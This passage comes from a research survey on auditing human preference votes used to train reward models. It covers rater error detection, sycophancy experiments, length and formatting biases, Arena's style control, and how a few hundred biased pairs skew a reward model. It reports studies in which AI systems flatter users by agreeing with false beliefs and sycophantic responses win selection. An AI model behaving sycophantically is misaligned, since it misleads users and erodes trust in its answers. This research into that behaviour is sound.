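An efficiency of 74% means the study needs about 35% more votes. The robust design loses little efficiency even if there turn out to be no interactions, so it is a good choice for an audit. A major reason for auditing correctness and formatting together is to find out whether good formatting makes raters more forgiving of errors.

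Mao and Kessels also revisited a real survey about which medical treatments deserve priority. Its designers had planned for 12 interaction weights but kept only six in their final model. Their design was 79% as efficient as the ideal one for that model, compared with 90% for a robust design. All of these comparisons between designs use simulated respondents who follow the logit model exactly, so they don't show how real people would cope with the pairs.

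### Language models as simulated raters

Language models could provide priors cheaply by answering the questions before any person does. Hung and colleagues measured how well models simulate respondents, although they did not use the answers to design experiments. They repeated six published conjoint studies with five language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave each simulated respondent a real participant's demographic profile and the same choices.

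The models usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly, with agreement near or above 70% in most studies, but they predicted its size much less accurately. The typical error in an AMCE often exceeded 5 percentage points, which is as large as the median effect in a set of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. Differences between models were often larger than the sampling error, and no model was consistently best. Hung and colleagues consider the models' performance an upper bound because the published results may have been in their training data. Newer models may do better.

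An auditor can therefore use simulated raters to guess whether a weight is positive or negative, but should allow for wide uncertainty about its size. When votes are close, an error of 5 points in an AMCE corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in a weight, which is half the earlier weight on length. A narrow prior taken from one model could produce the kind of design that failed in Walker and colleagues' tests. The audit also risks being circular, because a model trained on human preferences may reproduce the tastes of whoever supplied its training data.

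### Choosing the next pair from earlier votes

The auditor could use each rater's earlier answers to choose the next pair, instead of fixing the pairs in advance. Market researchers did this for decades with adaptive conjoint analysis, which picks the two products that a respondent seems to value most equally. Hauser and Toubia (2005) found in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that choosing pairs this way biases the weights.

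In a simulation, 1,000 people with identical preferences each rated how much they preferred one laptop bag to another in 20 pairs. The estimated weights were all too high, by 18% for the least valued feature and about 12% for the most valued. Because the error differed between features, it distorted the trade-offs between them as well as the overall scale.

The bias arises because the choice of question depends on errors in earlier answers. Suppose a respondent first compares a bag that has only a handle with one that has only a logo. If the handle seems more valuable, the most balanced next question is about the logo alone. The estimate for the handle then comes from adding the two answers. If the handle won partly through random error, no later question corrects it, and the handle's value stays inflated. If the logo had won by mistake, its value would have been inflated in the same way.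 When Hauser and Toubia redrew the random errors so that the errors no longer influenced which questions came next, the bias disappeared.

In a real experiment on laptop bags, the adaptive questions produced weights 42% larger on average than those from a fixed orthogonal design. The two versions went to different groups of only 80 and 88 people, so some of that gap could be chance. Respondents' errors were at least as large with the adaptive questions as with the fixed ones. Hauser and Toubia suggest asking people to choose instead of rating how strong their preference is, which would reduce the bias.

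Developers have a different reason to select pairs. A reward model learns little from a vote it can already predict, so a developer may prefer to pay for votes on pairs where the model is unsure. That can be sensible, because the goal is to predict preferences accurately, not estimate the weight on any one attribute. But it can make an audit of the resulting dataset misleading.

Suppose raters give length a weight of 0.4 and also value clarity, which the auditor hasn't measured. The reward model has learned both preferences, and the developer collects votes only on pairs whose responses the model scores equally. In each pair, the longer response must then be less clear, by just enough to offset its length. Votes split evenly, so the auditor estimates a weight of zero on length. Real selection is less extreme, but it also pushes the estimate toward zero. A developer can avoid this by setting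 aside a random sample of pairs for auditing and recording how it chose the rest.

### When to stop collecting votes

The number of votes an audit needs depends on the size of weights that nobody knows yet. If auditors repeatedly run a standard significance test as votes arrive and stop once the result looks clear, they raise the chance of a false positive. Molitor and colleagues simulated experiments in which no attribute had any effect, and tested one effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The effect was significant at some point in about 35% of the experiments, instead of the intended 5%.

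Their alternative converts the usual estimate and standard error into a running measure of evidence against a zero effect. If the effect is zero, the expected value of this measure is at most 1 no matter when the auditor looks, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check as often as they like and stop when the measure reaches 20. The guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the number of respondents grows.

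Stopping early saves the most when the true effect is larger than the auditor planned for. It saves more than 20% of the sample on average if the effect is 25% larger than planned, and about 65% if it is twice as large. However, intervals that allow for repeated checks are wider. Molitor and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 18,021 Europeans chose between asylum seekers. With all the data, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, while the wider intervals did so for 20. One effect of an applicant's reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, but the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800.

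These differences make it risky to stop an audit when the first weight becomes significant. It is better to continue until the intervals for all the important weights are narrow enough, because a weight close to zero on warmth is also a useful result. The auditor must still correct for testing many attributes and, before looking at any votes, choose the sample size at which the intervals will be tightest.

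Molitor and colleagues' method accounts for several votes coming from the same rater, but treats different raters as independent. If every rater judges the same 50 prompts, the intervals will keep narrowing as more raters join, although the auditor learns nothing about how the weights would change with other prompts. The auditor should therefore add new prompts along with new raters.

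## How much do raters reward correctness and honesty?

A small weight on correctness can mean that raters care little about errors, or that they care a lot but miss most of them. A developer might rewrite its annotation guidelines in the first case, but would do better to give raters more time, more expertise or a search engine in the second. An honest response may also admit uncertainty or contradict the user, and raters can dislike both even if they value the truth. An audit therefore needs to estimate how much raters penalize an error they know about, how often they notice errors, and how they react to honest behavior.

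### Missing errors and tolerating them

Suppose two responses differ only in one error. Raters notice it with probability d and then choose with a weight of w on correctness. Raters who miss it choose at random. The correct response wins with probability

P = d × 1/(1 + exp(−w)) + (1 − d) × 1/2

| Weight on a known error | Chance of noticing it | Correct response wins | Weight an audit finds |
|---|---|---|---|
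| 3.0 | 100% | 95% | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 73% | 0.98 |
| 3.0 | 20% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 0.37 | 100% | 59% | 0.37 |

Raters who strongly dislike errors but notice only a fifth of them produce the same votes as raters who notice every error but barely mind. Choice modelers would call the first case attribute non-attendance, which means choosing without considering an attribute that differs between the options.

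How often raters notice errors also limits the weight. If they notice 20% of errors, the correct response can't win more than 60% of the time, however much they dislike errors. For the weight to reach 1.2, as in the earlier worked example, they would have to notice at least 54% of errors.

The estimated weight on correctness can even be negative if many raters believe the false version. Suppose 30% of raters know that a candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win, 50% are sure it is 250, and the rest don't know. If raters put a weight of 3 on whatever they believe is correct, the true answer beats the false one only 41% of the time.

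Severe errors affect votes more than minor ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, had GPT-4-Turbo list the errors in about 5,200 pairs of Arena responses and grade each error as minor, moderate or severe. They fitted one logit to the users' votes and another to GPT-4-Turbo's choices between the same responses. The table shows how often a response wins if it has fewer errors of one severity and is otherwise equal.

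| Fewer errors of this kind | Arena users | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49% | 50% |
| Moderate | 52% | 58% |
| Severe | 63% | 76% |

The users' column resembles the accuracy curve that Fradkin and colleagues found on Arena, which is steepest for the worst responses. Severe errors are probably both more important and easier to notice, and we can't separate these two effects using votes alone. The statistical model also pulls weights toward zero, especially where it has few comparisons, so it may understate how much users dislike moderate errors.

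Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is. However, the comparison favors the model because GPT-4-Turbo also compiled the list of errors. The list therefore left out any error that the model couldn't recognize, but could include errors that users hadn't noticed.

### Errors in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a response's tone changes how many errors raters notice. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Each model received either no instruction about tone or an instruction to be cautious, be assertive, use simple language or use complex language. Raters did not see these instructions. The researchers varied assertiveness and complexity one at a time, so the experiment can't show their combined effect.

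Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 responses. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although simple responses also seemed less assertive. The group marking errors was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

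| Instruction to the model | Factual error, according to crowdworkers | Factual error, according to researchers | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Assertive responses had the second-highest error rate, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so the differences in true error rates could partly be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' and the researchers' error judgments is much larger than those differences.

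The last column understates how often an individual worker notices an error. Four crowdworkers checked each response, and the researchers used the majority's answer, counting a tie as half an error. If each worker independently noticed 30% of errors and raised no false alarms, this rule would record only 22%. Under the same assumptions, the figures imply that an individual worker notices about 55% of errors in cautious text and 18% in assertive text.

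These rates could make raters look more forgiving than they are. If raters gave a weight of 3 to errors they knew about, an audit would find a correctness weight of 1.1 in cautious text and 0.3 in assertive text. Raters miss errors in assertive text, but an auditor might conclude that they notice the errors and excuse them.

An earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that ratings also depend on how much attention raters pay to errors. Some crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten types of error, and others rated only their overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these quality ratings most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much smaller effects. The crowdworkers who checked for errors also rated quality, and their ratings followed the errors more closely.

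Asking raters to mark errors is also an imperfect measure of how well they detect them. Hosking and colleagues sometimes deliberately paired responses with the wrong prompts. Crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though they were supposed to judge facts regardless of the request. Disliking a response apparently made them suspect errors in it.

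### Votes for agreement

Sycophancy conflicts with honesty, but many raters presumably enjoy it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data on 23 features, then fitted a logit model to the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response won. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but the model using all 23 predicted 71% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset.

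Agreeing with users is a fault only when they are wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They measured the gap between how often the more agreeable response won and how often the less agreeable one did.

| | Anthropic's public data | Arena | Community Alignment |
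|---|---|---|---|
| Winner agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Winner agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference for agreement as weak, and argue that it often appears where agreement is appropriate. It is weak partly because the two responses often agree with the user equally. When they differ, the more agreeable response wins 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. But on Arena, the gap is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it is hard to describe agreement with invalid claims as appropriate.

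The gaps are not adjusted for other attributes, which Sharma and colleagues' regression tried to hold fixed, so the more agreeable response may also be longer or more helpful. The raters' roles may matter too. Only Arena's voters came with their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values.

### Can raters recognize a persuasive falsehood?

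Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. In each conversation, a user stated one and asked for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed. To make the agreeing response persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between the two responses in each pair.

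The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible. They were judging responses to someone else's false belief, so the experiment mainly tested whether they could recognize a well-argued falsehood, not whether they liked being agreed with. Raters who held the belief themselves might have chosen the sycophantic response more often.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 made similar mistakes, and its ratings also depended on how the correction was written. It rated the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated an explained correction above the sycophantic response, but for the most plausible misconceptions it rated the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. An auditor who compares sycophantic responses only with bare corrections may therefore measure a preference for explanations rather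 than for sycophancy.

Even occasional scoring mistakes matter when a developer selects responses by their scores. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 responses to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the highest-scoring response was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have selected a sycophantic response about 25% of the time.

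### Why experiments with users disagree

Three studies in 2026 let people use chatbots that differed in sycophancy, and they seem at first to contradict one another.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that responded in one of these two ways.

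Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each participant one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement, the ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a test where users repeatedly challenged the answers, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails.

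In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about money, public policy and other matters. Before deciding, some consulted an ordinary chatbot and some a more sycophantic one. Participants rated each chatbot they used and chose whether to use the same one again, knowing that their choice might take effect.

| Study | Versions compared | Finding |
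|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming, disapproving | Affirming replies scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, ordinary, two sycophantic | The objective version scored lower than the others for respect and satisfaction; the ordinary and sycophantic ones did not differ significantly |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, more sycophantic | The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment |

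The results are compatible if people dislike disapproval but care little about extra agreement once they have some. Cheng and colleagues compared only the two extremes, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. All 102 other models they tested also raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones. Naveed and Fain's study covers both parts of the range, and ratings changed mainly between the objective and ordinary versions. However, each of their studies had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed moderate differences among the other three versions.

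The task may also matter, since people may want support when they describe a quarrel but can use a counterargument when they are about to make a decision. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, while the more sycophantic one had no clear effect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated affirmation highly, even though it made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

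A cold tone could explain some of the low ratings for honest chatbots. Naveed and Fain told the objective version to be respectful, but criticism may still have sounded harsher than agreement. Cheng and colleagues tested this in one experiment by presenting both affirming and disapproving replies in warm and neutral styles. Style had no significant effect on quality ratings, which suggests the content mattered more.

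The effect of agreement seems to level off, so a single weight for it depends on which versions an experiment compares. An auditor needs at least three levels, such as contradicting the user, taking no side and agreeing, and should include both true and false claims. The auditor also needs votes on pairs of responses, because participants in these three studies rated chatbots or replies one at a time. Raters may judge a correction differently when they see it beside a response that agrees with the user.

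### Agreement can win because nobody checks it

Raters may favor responses that agree with them even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. People tend to check surprising claims more carefully, so they are more likely to miss an error that matches their beliefs.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026) built this habit into a mathematical model in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. A user asks about a topic without knowing how reliable the AI is on it, and the AI's developer wants the AI to look as reliable as advertised. The developer decides in advance how far the AI's answers should depart from the AI's best estimate. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior belief than that estimate is.

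If users check all answers equally often, the developer does best by exaggerating the AI's answers. A reliable source relies more on its own evidence, so its answers differ more from what users expect, and a less reliable AI can imitate it by moving its answers further from those expectations. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the developer does best by moving at least some answers toward the user's belief, because a check tends to expose a less reliable AI. This is true even if users don't prefer answers that agree with them.

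The model describes developers and users and uses no data from raters, but the same habit would distort raters' votes. Suppose raters check half of the answers that contradict them and a tenth of those that agree with them. A check reveals any error, raters give known errors a weight of 3, and they don't care about agreement. Between two wrong answers, the one that agrees with the rater wins 68% of the time. An audit would report a weight of 0.76 on agreement, entirely because raters missed errors.

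The weight on correctness would vary too. When the wrong answer contradicts the rater and the correct one agrees, the correct one wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.98. When the wrong answer agrees with the rater, the correct one wins only 55% of the time, or a weight of 0.18.

### Telling raters the truth

Researchers can separate raters' preference for agreement from their failure to check answers by telling some raters the correct answer before they judge. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered such an experiment in May 2026, in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, but had not published results by early December.

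The plan calls for 800 American adults to answer 40 multiple-choice questions each. Half of them get questions about English usage and mathematics, and half get questions about American demographic groups that people often misjudge. On 30 of the questions, the participant then sees an AI's answer, estimates the chance that it is correct and gives it zero to five stars, for a total of 24,000 ratings. Participants can earn more for accurate estimates, and their ratings influence what an AI will tell them, which gives them a reason to rate honestly.

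Half of the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's, and half learn it afterwards. The two groups' ratings measure different things:

| Difference in ratings | Truth unknown | Truth known |
|---|---|---|
| Correct minus wrong answers | Dislike of errors, reduced by failure to notice them | Dislike of known errors |
| Agreeing minus disagreeing answers | Taste for agreement, plus the belief that agreeing answers are more likely to be right | Taste for agreement |

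If correct answers earned 2.5 more stars than wrong ones when participants knew the truth, but only half a star more when they didn't, most of the missing reward for correctness would be due to participants not being able to tell which answers were correct. Preference datasets usually resemble the ratings from participants who didn't know the truth, because nobody tells raters which answers are correct.

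When a participant answers correctly, the AI agrees 75% of the time. When a participant answers wrongly, it agrees 45% of the time in one half of the sample and 25% in the other, but gives the correct answer about equally often in both (44% and 47%). Caprini and colleagues can therefore vary agreement while keeping accuracy nearly constant. The AI's explanations come from ten templates chosen independently of correctness and agreement, so confident wording is no more likely to accompany one kind of answer than another.

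Randomization can't produce every combination of correctness and agreement for the same participant and question, because a correct AI answer always agrees with a participant who was right and disagrees with one who was wrong. Comparing agreement with disagreement among correct answers therefore also compares easy questions with hard ones, although the researchers plan to adjust for differences between questions and participants. Wrong answers allow a cleaner comparison, because the AI can either repeat a participant's mistake or make a different one. If participants who know the correct answer still give more stars to the repeated mistake, they probably like the agreement itself.

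### Hedging and admitted limits

Li and colleagues found that Arena users clearly disliked responses that admitted a limit, particularly in casual conversation and after unsafe requests. Supporting an opinion the user had expressed was one of the properties that helped a response most. How well a response corrected the user's mistakes had little effect on their preferences.

However, responses that admit a limit often don't answer the question. When the request is unsafe, the admission may be a refusal. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. One cautious model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could vote against that response because it doesn't answer the question, so the vote doesn't show that the rater dislikes honesty.

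Hedging can still count against a response that answers the question. Cautious responses received the lowest quality ratings in the experiment. Even with refusals left out, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers may have taken hedging as a sign of error, or checked hedged claims more carefully.

A rater who sees one response also can't tell whether the uncertainty it expresses is justified. When a chatbot says it is 70% sure, that figure is well calibrated if about 70% of such answers are right. Checking this takes many answers, so a single vote can only reward or punish how the uncertainty comes across to the rater.

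Poor error detection makes this worse for an honest chatbot. Suppose hedging lowers a response's utility by 0.3 when raters see no error, but raises it by 0.8 when they find one, because they prefer a cautious mistake to a confident one. If 10% of responses contain an error and raters find all of them, the average effect of hedging is −0.19. If they find only a fifth, it falls to −0.28, because they miss most of the cases in which hedging was justified. A reward model trained on their votes would penalize hedging more strongly, even though the raters' preferences had not changed.

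In the election example, an auditor could test for this by adding a version that expresses doubt about the number of electoral votes itself, and using it with both 270 and 250. Half the raters would learn the correct number before voting. The auditor could then see whether raters give the chatbot any credit for doubting a wrong number.

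## How much do raters reward length, formatting and tone?

Published estimates of the reward for length differ even in sign, although a program can count words exactly. The first two results below are win rates from Fradkin and colleagues and from Prolific. The others compare the average lengths of winning and losing responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports word counts for nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons, *Preference learning in shades of gray* covers Anthropic's public data, and Wang and colleagues report figures for HelpSteer3-Preference.

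| Votes | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | One response about three times as long, with equal accuracy scores | Longer one wins 60% |
| HUMAINE | One conversation a standard deviation longer, with models of equal strength | Longer one wins 49% |
| Arena | Winners and losers | 192 and 160 words, a gap of 20% |
| Anthropic's public data | Winners and losers | 956 and 940 characters, a gap of 2% |
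| HelpSteer3-Preference, English | Winners and losers | Winners 9–19% longer |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, other languages | Winners and losers | Winners 4% longer |

### Why the figures for length disagree

Gaps between winners and losers depend on how much the paired responses differ in length to begin with. Suppose each extra character adds w to a response's log-odds of winning. If w is small, winners are longer than losers by an average of about

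wσ²/2

where σ is the standard deviation of the length difference within pairs. With a weight of 0.1 per 100 characters, the gap is 5 characters when σ is 100 and 80 characters when σ is 400. Most pairs in Anthropic's data differ little in length, so even raters who liked long responses would have produced a small gap. The sample records in *Preference learning in shades of gray* also include the whole conversation, which both responses share. If the averages include it too, the 16-character gap is a larger share of the responses themselves than 2%.

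The estimated reward for length also depends on the choice of model. Caoui fitted several models to the same 85,257 Arena votes. With one weight for everybody, the weight on length was 0.09 per standard deviation (about 1,200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words). The average weight rose to 0.49 when users could differ in taste, and to 0.69 when tastes could also depend on the prompt. The implied win rate for the longer response, averaged over users, rises from 52% to about 60% and then 64%. The single weight is probably lower because a few responses are extremely long and often lose, and a model with one weight can fit those losses only by lowering the reward for length everywhere.

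Most of the difference between Caoui's estimate of 0.69 and the 0.39 that Fradkin and colleagues found comes from the units. Caoui assumes that every extra token adds the same amount, while Fradkin and colleagues assume that every tripling of length does. The two estimates are about the same for an increase from about 340 tokens to 1,010, a common range on Arena. For an increase from 100 tokens to 300, Caoui's weight implies a gain of only 0.12. Caoui's figures also imply that 26% of users prefer shorter responses, compared with 9% in the other study.

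HUMAINE's slightly negative result is harder to explain, and controlling for model strength barely changes it. HUMAINE's participants judged whole conversations, whereas Arena's conversations average 1.3 turns. A long conversation may mean the chatbot needed several attempts, or the participant had to read a lot of text to get one answer.

Length can also be a proxy for content. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to separate the two with the double rewriting described earlier. GPT-4o was told to lengthen a response without changing anything else, then to shorten the result, and three people compared the two rewrites. Among the 89 pairs with a clear majority, people preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. They seem to dislike padding, although the rewriter sometimes also added jargon, which people disliked even more. This was only a tendency, since the three raters were unanimous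 on only about one pair in six.

Raters can tell padding from useful detail, but a token count includes both. About 31% of the written reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference mention length or detail, in words ranging from "comprehensive" to "verbose". Replacing the token count with a judge's verbosity score could change the sign of the estimated weight, even with the same votes.

### Weights that depend on the question

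Someone who asks for a concise script probably wants a shorter response than someone who asks for a detailed travel plan. Caoui built this into the choice model by letting each attribute's weight vary with the prompt:

weight = average + prompt adjustment + user's own taste

The adjustment starts from an embedding of the prompt, a list of 3,072 numbers. That is too many to estimate a separate effect for each, so Caoui compressed them into three scores with partial least squares, which finds combinations of the numbers that predict what people rewarded. The usual method keeps the combinations that vary most across prompts, but the top three captured less than 6% of the variation and need not be related to preferences. To measure what people rewarded, Caoui took the difference in an attribute between the two responses in each vote, and made it positive if the response with more of it won and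 negative if it lost. The three scores are the combinations that best track these signed differences.

The model also includes a separate effect for each of 70 language models. The table shows the average weights, the win rates for the average user, and the share of users who like each change. The last two columns follow from Caoui's estimates.

| Change to one response | Weight | Changed response wins | Users who like the change |
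|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | 0.69 | 67% | 74% |
| Adds a table | 0.21 | 55% | 60% |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 0.10 | 53% | 56% |
| Adds emoji | 0.09 | 52% | 53% |
| Positive tone instead of neutral | 0.05 | 51% | 55% |
| Negative tone instead of neutral | −0.34 | 42% | 21% |
| Tentative wording instead of neutral | −0.22 | 45% | 20% |

The figures for tables and emoji are close to those from Fradkin and colleagues, who used the same data releases. Users penalize a negative tone much more than they reward a cheerful one. Before the weights could vary with the prompt, the estimates suggested the opposite, with 0.19 for a positive tone and almost nothing for a negative one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* also found little reward for pleasantness in Anthropic's data, where the correlation with being chosen was 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007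 for polite phrases.

Readability has almost no effect on average because its effects cancel across tasks. Caoui found that long words help in mathematics and coding but hurt in most requests for practical guidance. Other features vary by task too:

| Feature | Where it helps most | Where it does little or hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Information seeking, practical guidance | Writing |
| Bold text | Mathematics, information seeking | Most other tasks |
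| Positive tone | Most tasks | Coding |
| Length | Writing, conversation, information, guidance | Positive everywhere, but smaller in mathematics and coding |

Tentative wording tends to hurt in every task.

Preferences for tone, readability and formatting vary more between users than between prompts, so a developer could adapt formatting to each question and still leave many users dissatisfied. The importance of a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, varies more between prompts than between users. Users broadly agree that ability is good, but it matters more for some tasks than for others.

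Ten more points on a 100-point benchmark index of seven tests add 0.34 to a response's utility, so adding a table raises utility about as much as six more points would. This comparison is rough because the index measures a model's general ability, while the table is a feature of one response.

Caoui then asked why Arena-style users would have been better off with the chatbots of July 2025 than with those of July 2024. After reweighting the prompts to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, Caoui attributed 61% of the average user's gain to more capable models and the rest to style. For practical guidance, style accounted for 44–47% of the gain. But this calculation treats length as style, and the average Arena response grew from 563 tokens to 995 between the two periods. If the extra tokens contained useful information, part of the gain attributed to style came from better content.

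### Arena's style control

The same problem affects chatbot rankings. Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its votes, so a chatbot can rise by writing long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 Arena's team introduced an alternative ranking with style control, which adds differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + style weights × style differences

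The scores s(A) and s(B) then describe how the two models would compare if their responses had the same style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the new ranking, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell.

For example, suppose model X beats model Y in 55% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.20, and X's responses are always one standard deviation longer. If the weight on length is 0.39, the difference in scores after style control is 0.20 − 0.39 = −0.19, so Y would be expected to win 55% of comparisons at equal length.

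This correction may be too large, because X's responses may be longer because they contain more. If half of the 0.39 is a reward for completeness, the correction should be only about 0.20, and the two models would tie. Including a score for each model doesn't solve this because, as Caoui points out, a model's longer responses may also be its more complete ones. The evidence that people dislike padding strengthens the objection, since it suggests that much of the reward for length on Arena is for the added content.

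Style control is still useful for measuring how far a ranking depends on style. It can't show how a chatbot would do if its developer shortened the responses, because shortening them could also remove content.

### Do reward models share raters' tastes?

A reward model's scores can differ from what people want. Bharadwaj and colleagues used four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection, to score their rewritten pairs. The table shows how often people and the reward models preferred the version with more of a feature, and the last column shows the result after a correction.

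| Exaggerated feature | People | Reward models | Reward models after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 45.2% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 23% |

Jargon barely affected the reward models' choices, so their error was a failure to learn that people dislike it. The reward models did match people's strong preference for more structured versions, choosing those versions 89.5% of the time.

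Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the mismatch to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time, and responses with lists beat those without them 65.5% of the time. Jargon may have won because it often appears in expert answers, and a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Wang and colleagues note that Skywork combines human votes with language model judgments. The people who judged the rewrites were also a different group from those who voted.

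For the correction, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the losing response to add it, and kept the original verdict. The last column shows the results of training on 1,500 such pairs, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. Average accuracy on a standard test fell by only about 0.9%. The reward models favored long responses less often after the correction. But the share of length pairs on which their choices differed from people's fell by just 3.6 percentage points, so they had learned little about when length is useful.

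### How few votes it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favor formatted responses. They removed every pair with bold text or lists from a dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted response always won. The test used 200 pairs for each format, and the responses in each pair differed only in formatting.

| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
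|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before any were removed, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% at most about 500. The larger amount raised the weight on lists from 0.04 to 1.24 in log-odds, which is about the weight on correctness in the earlier worked example.

This experiment is a severe test because the added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about the format, and the formatted response won every one. A logit fitted to those pairs alone would give the format an infinite weight. In an ordinary dataset, formatted responses also lose. On Arena, 39% of winners and 32% of losers had lists, so a few hundred extra votes for lists would matter less. Such votes would distort a reward model most when the format is rare in the data.

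Deleting formatted responses is a poor remedy. In a separate experiment, it removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success training a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format. Training penalizes correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting, and the developer then uses only the quality score. The model's preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. This is style control inside a reward model and has the same weakness. If good answers tend to have more lists, the penalty also works against giving those answers higher quality scores.

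### How a small weight grows in training

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference and another on the non-English part. They tested both on questions with a correct and an incorrect response. When both responses were concise, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was verbose, the English model's accuracy fell to 60%, but the non-English model's fell only to 78%.

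They then used each reward model to train the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows average response lengths, in characters, on three sets of test prompts.

| Test prompts | Before training | With the English reward model | With the multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 1,828 | 6,920 | 1,830 |
| Arena Hard | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 |
| WildBench | 3,790 | 13,133 | 3,607 |

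Preferred responses were 9–19% longer than rejected ones, but training on these preferences made the models' responses 3.4 to 3.8 times as long. When asked for a folk tune in text-based music notation, the English-trained model also explained the notation, discussed its choices, recommended software and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that beginners would find these additions useful and that many annotators may have been beginners. The longer responses also scored higher on all three tests, although language models judged them.

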